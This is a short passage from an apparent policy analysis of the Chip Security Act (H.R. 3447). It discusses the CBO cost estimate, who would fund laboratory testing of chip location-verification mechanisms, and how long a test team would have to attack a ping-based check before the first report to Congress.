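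Paying for laboratory testing could be an obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version of the bill would require ten full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031, to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list any laboratory testing, so Congress would have to fund it separately or make chip companies pay. If the companies pay, Commerce should choose the laboratory.

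The June text also narrows what a laboratory would have to test. Mechanisms must use techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and the text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. That favours software and firmware, which a laboratory can obtain and start attacking immediately. A team that started at enactment would have 210 days before the first report to Congress, enough for a serious attack on a ping-based check and at least one round of repairs.
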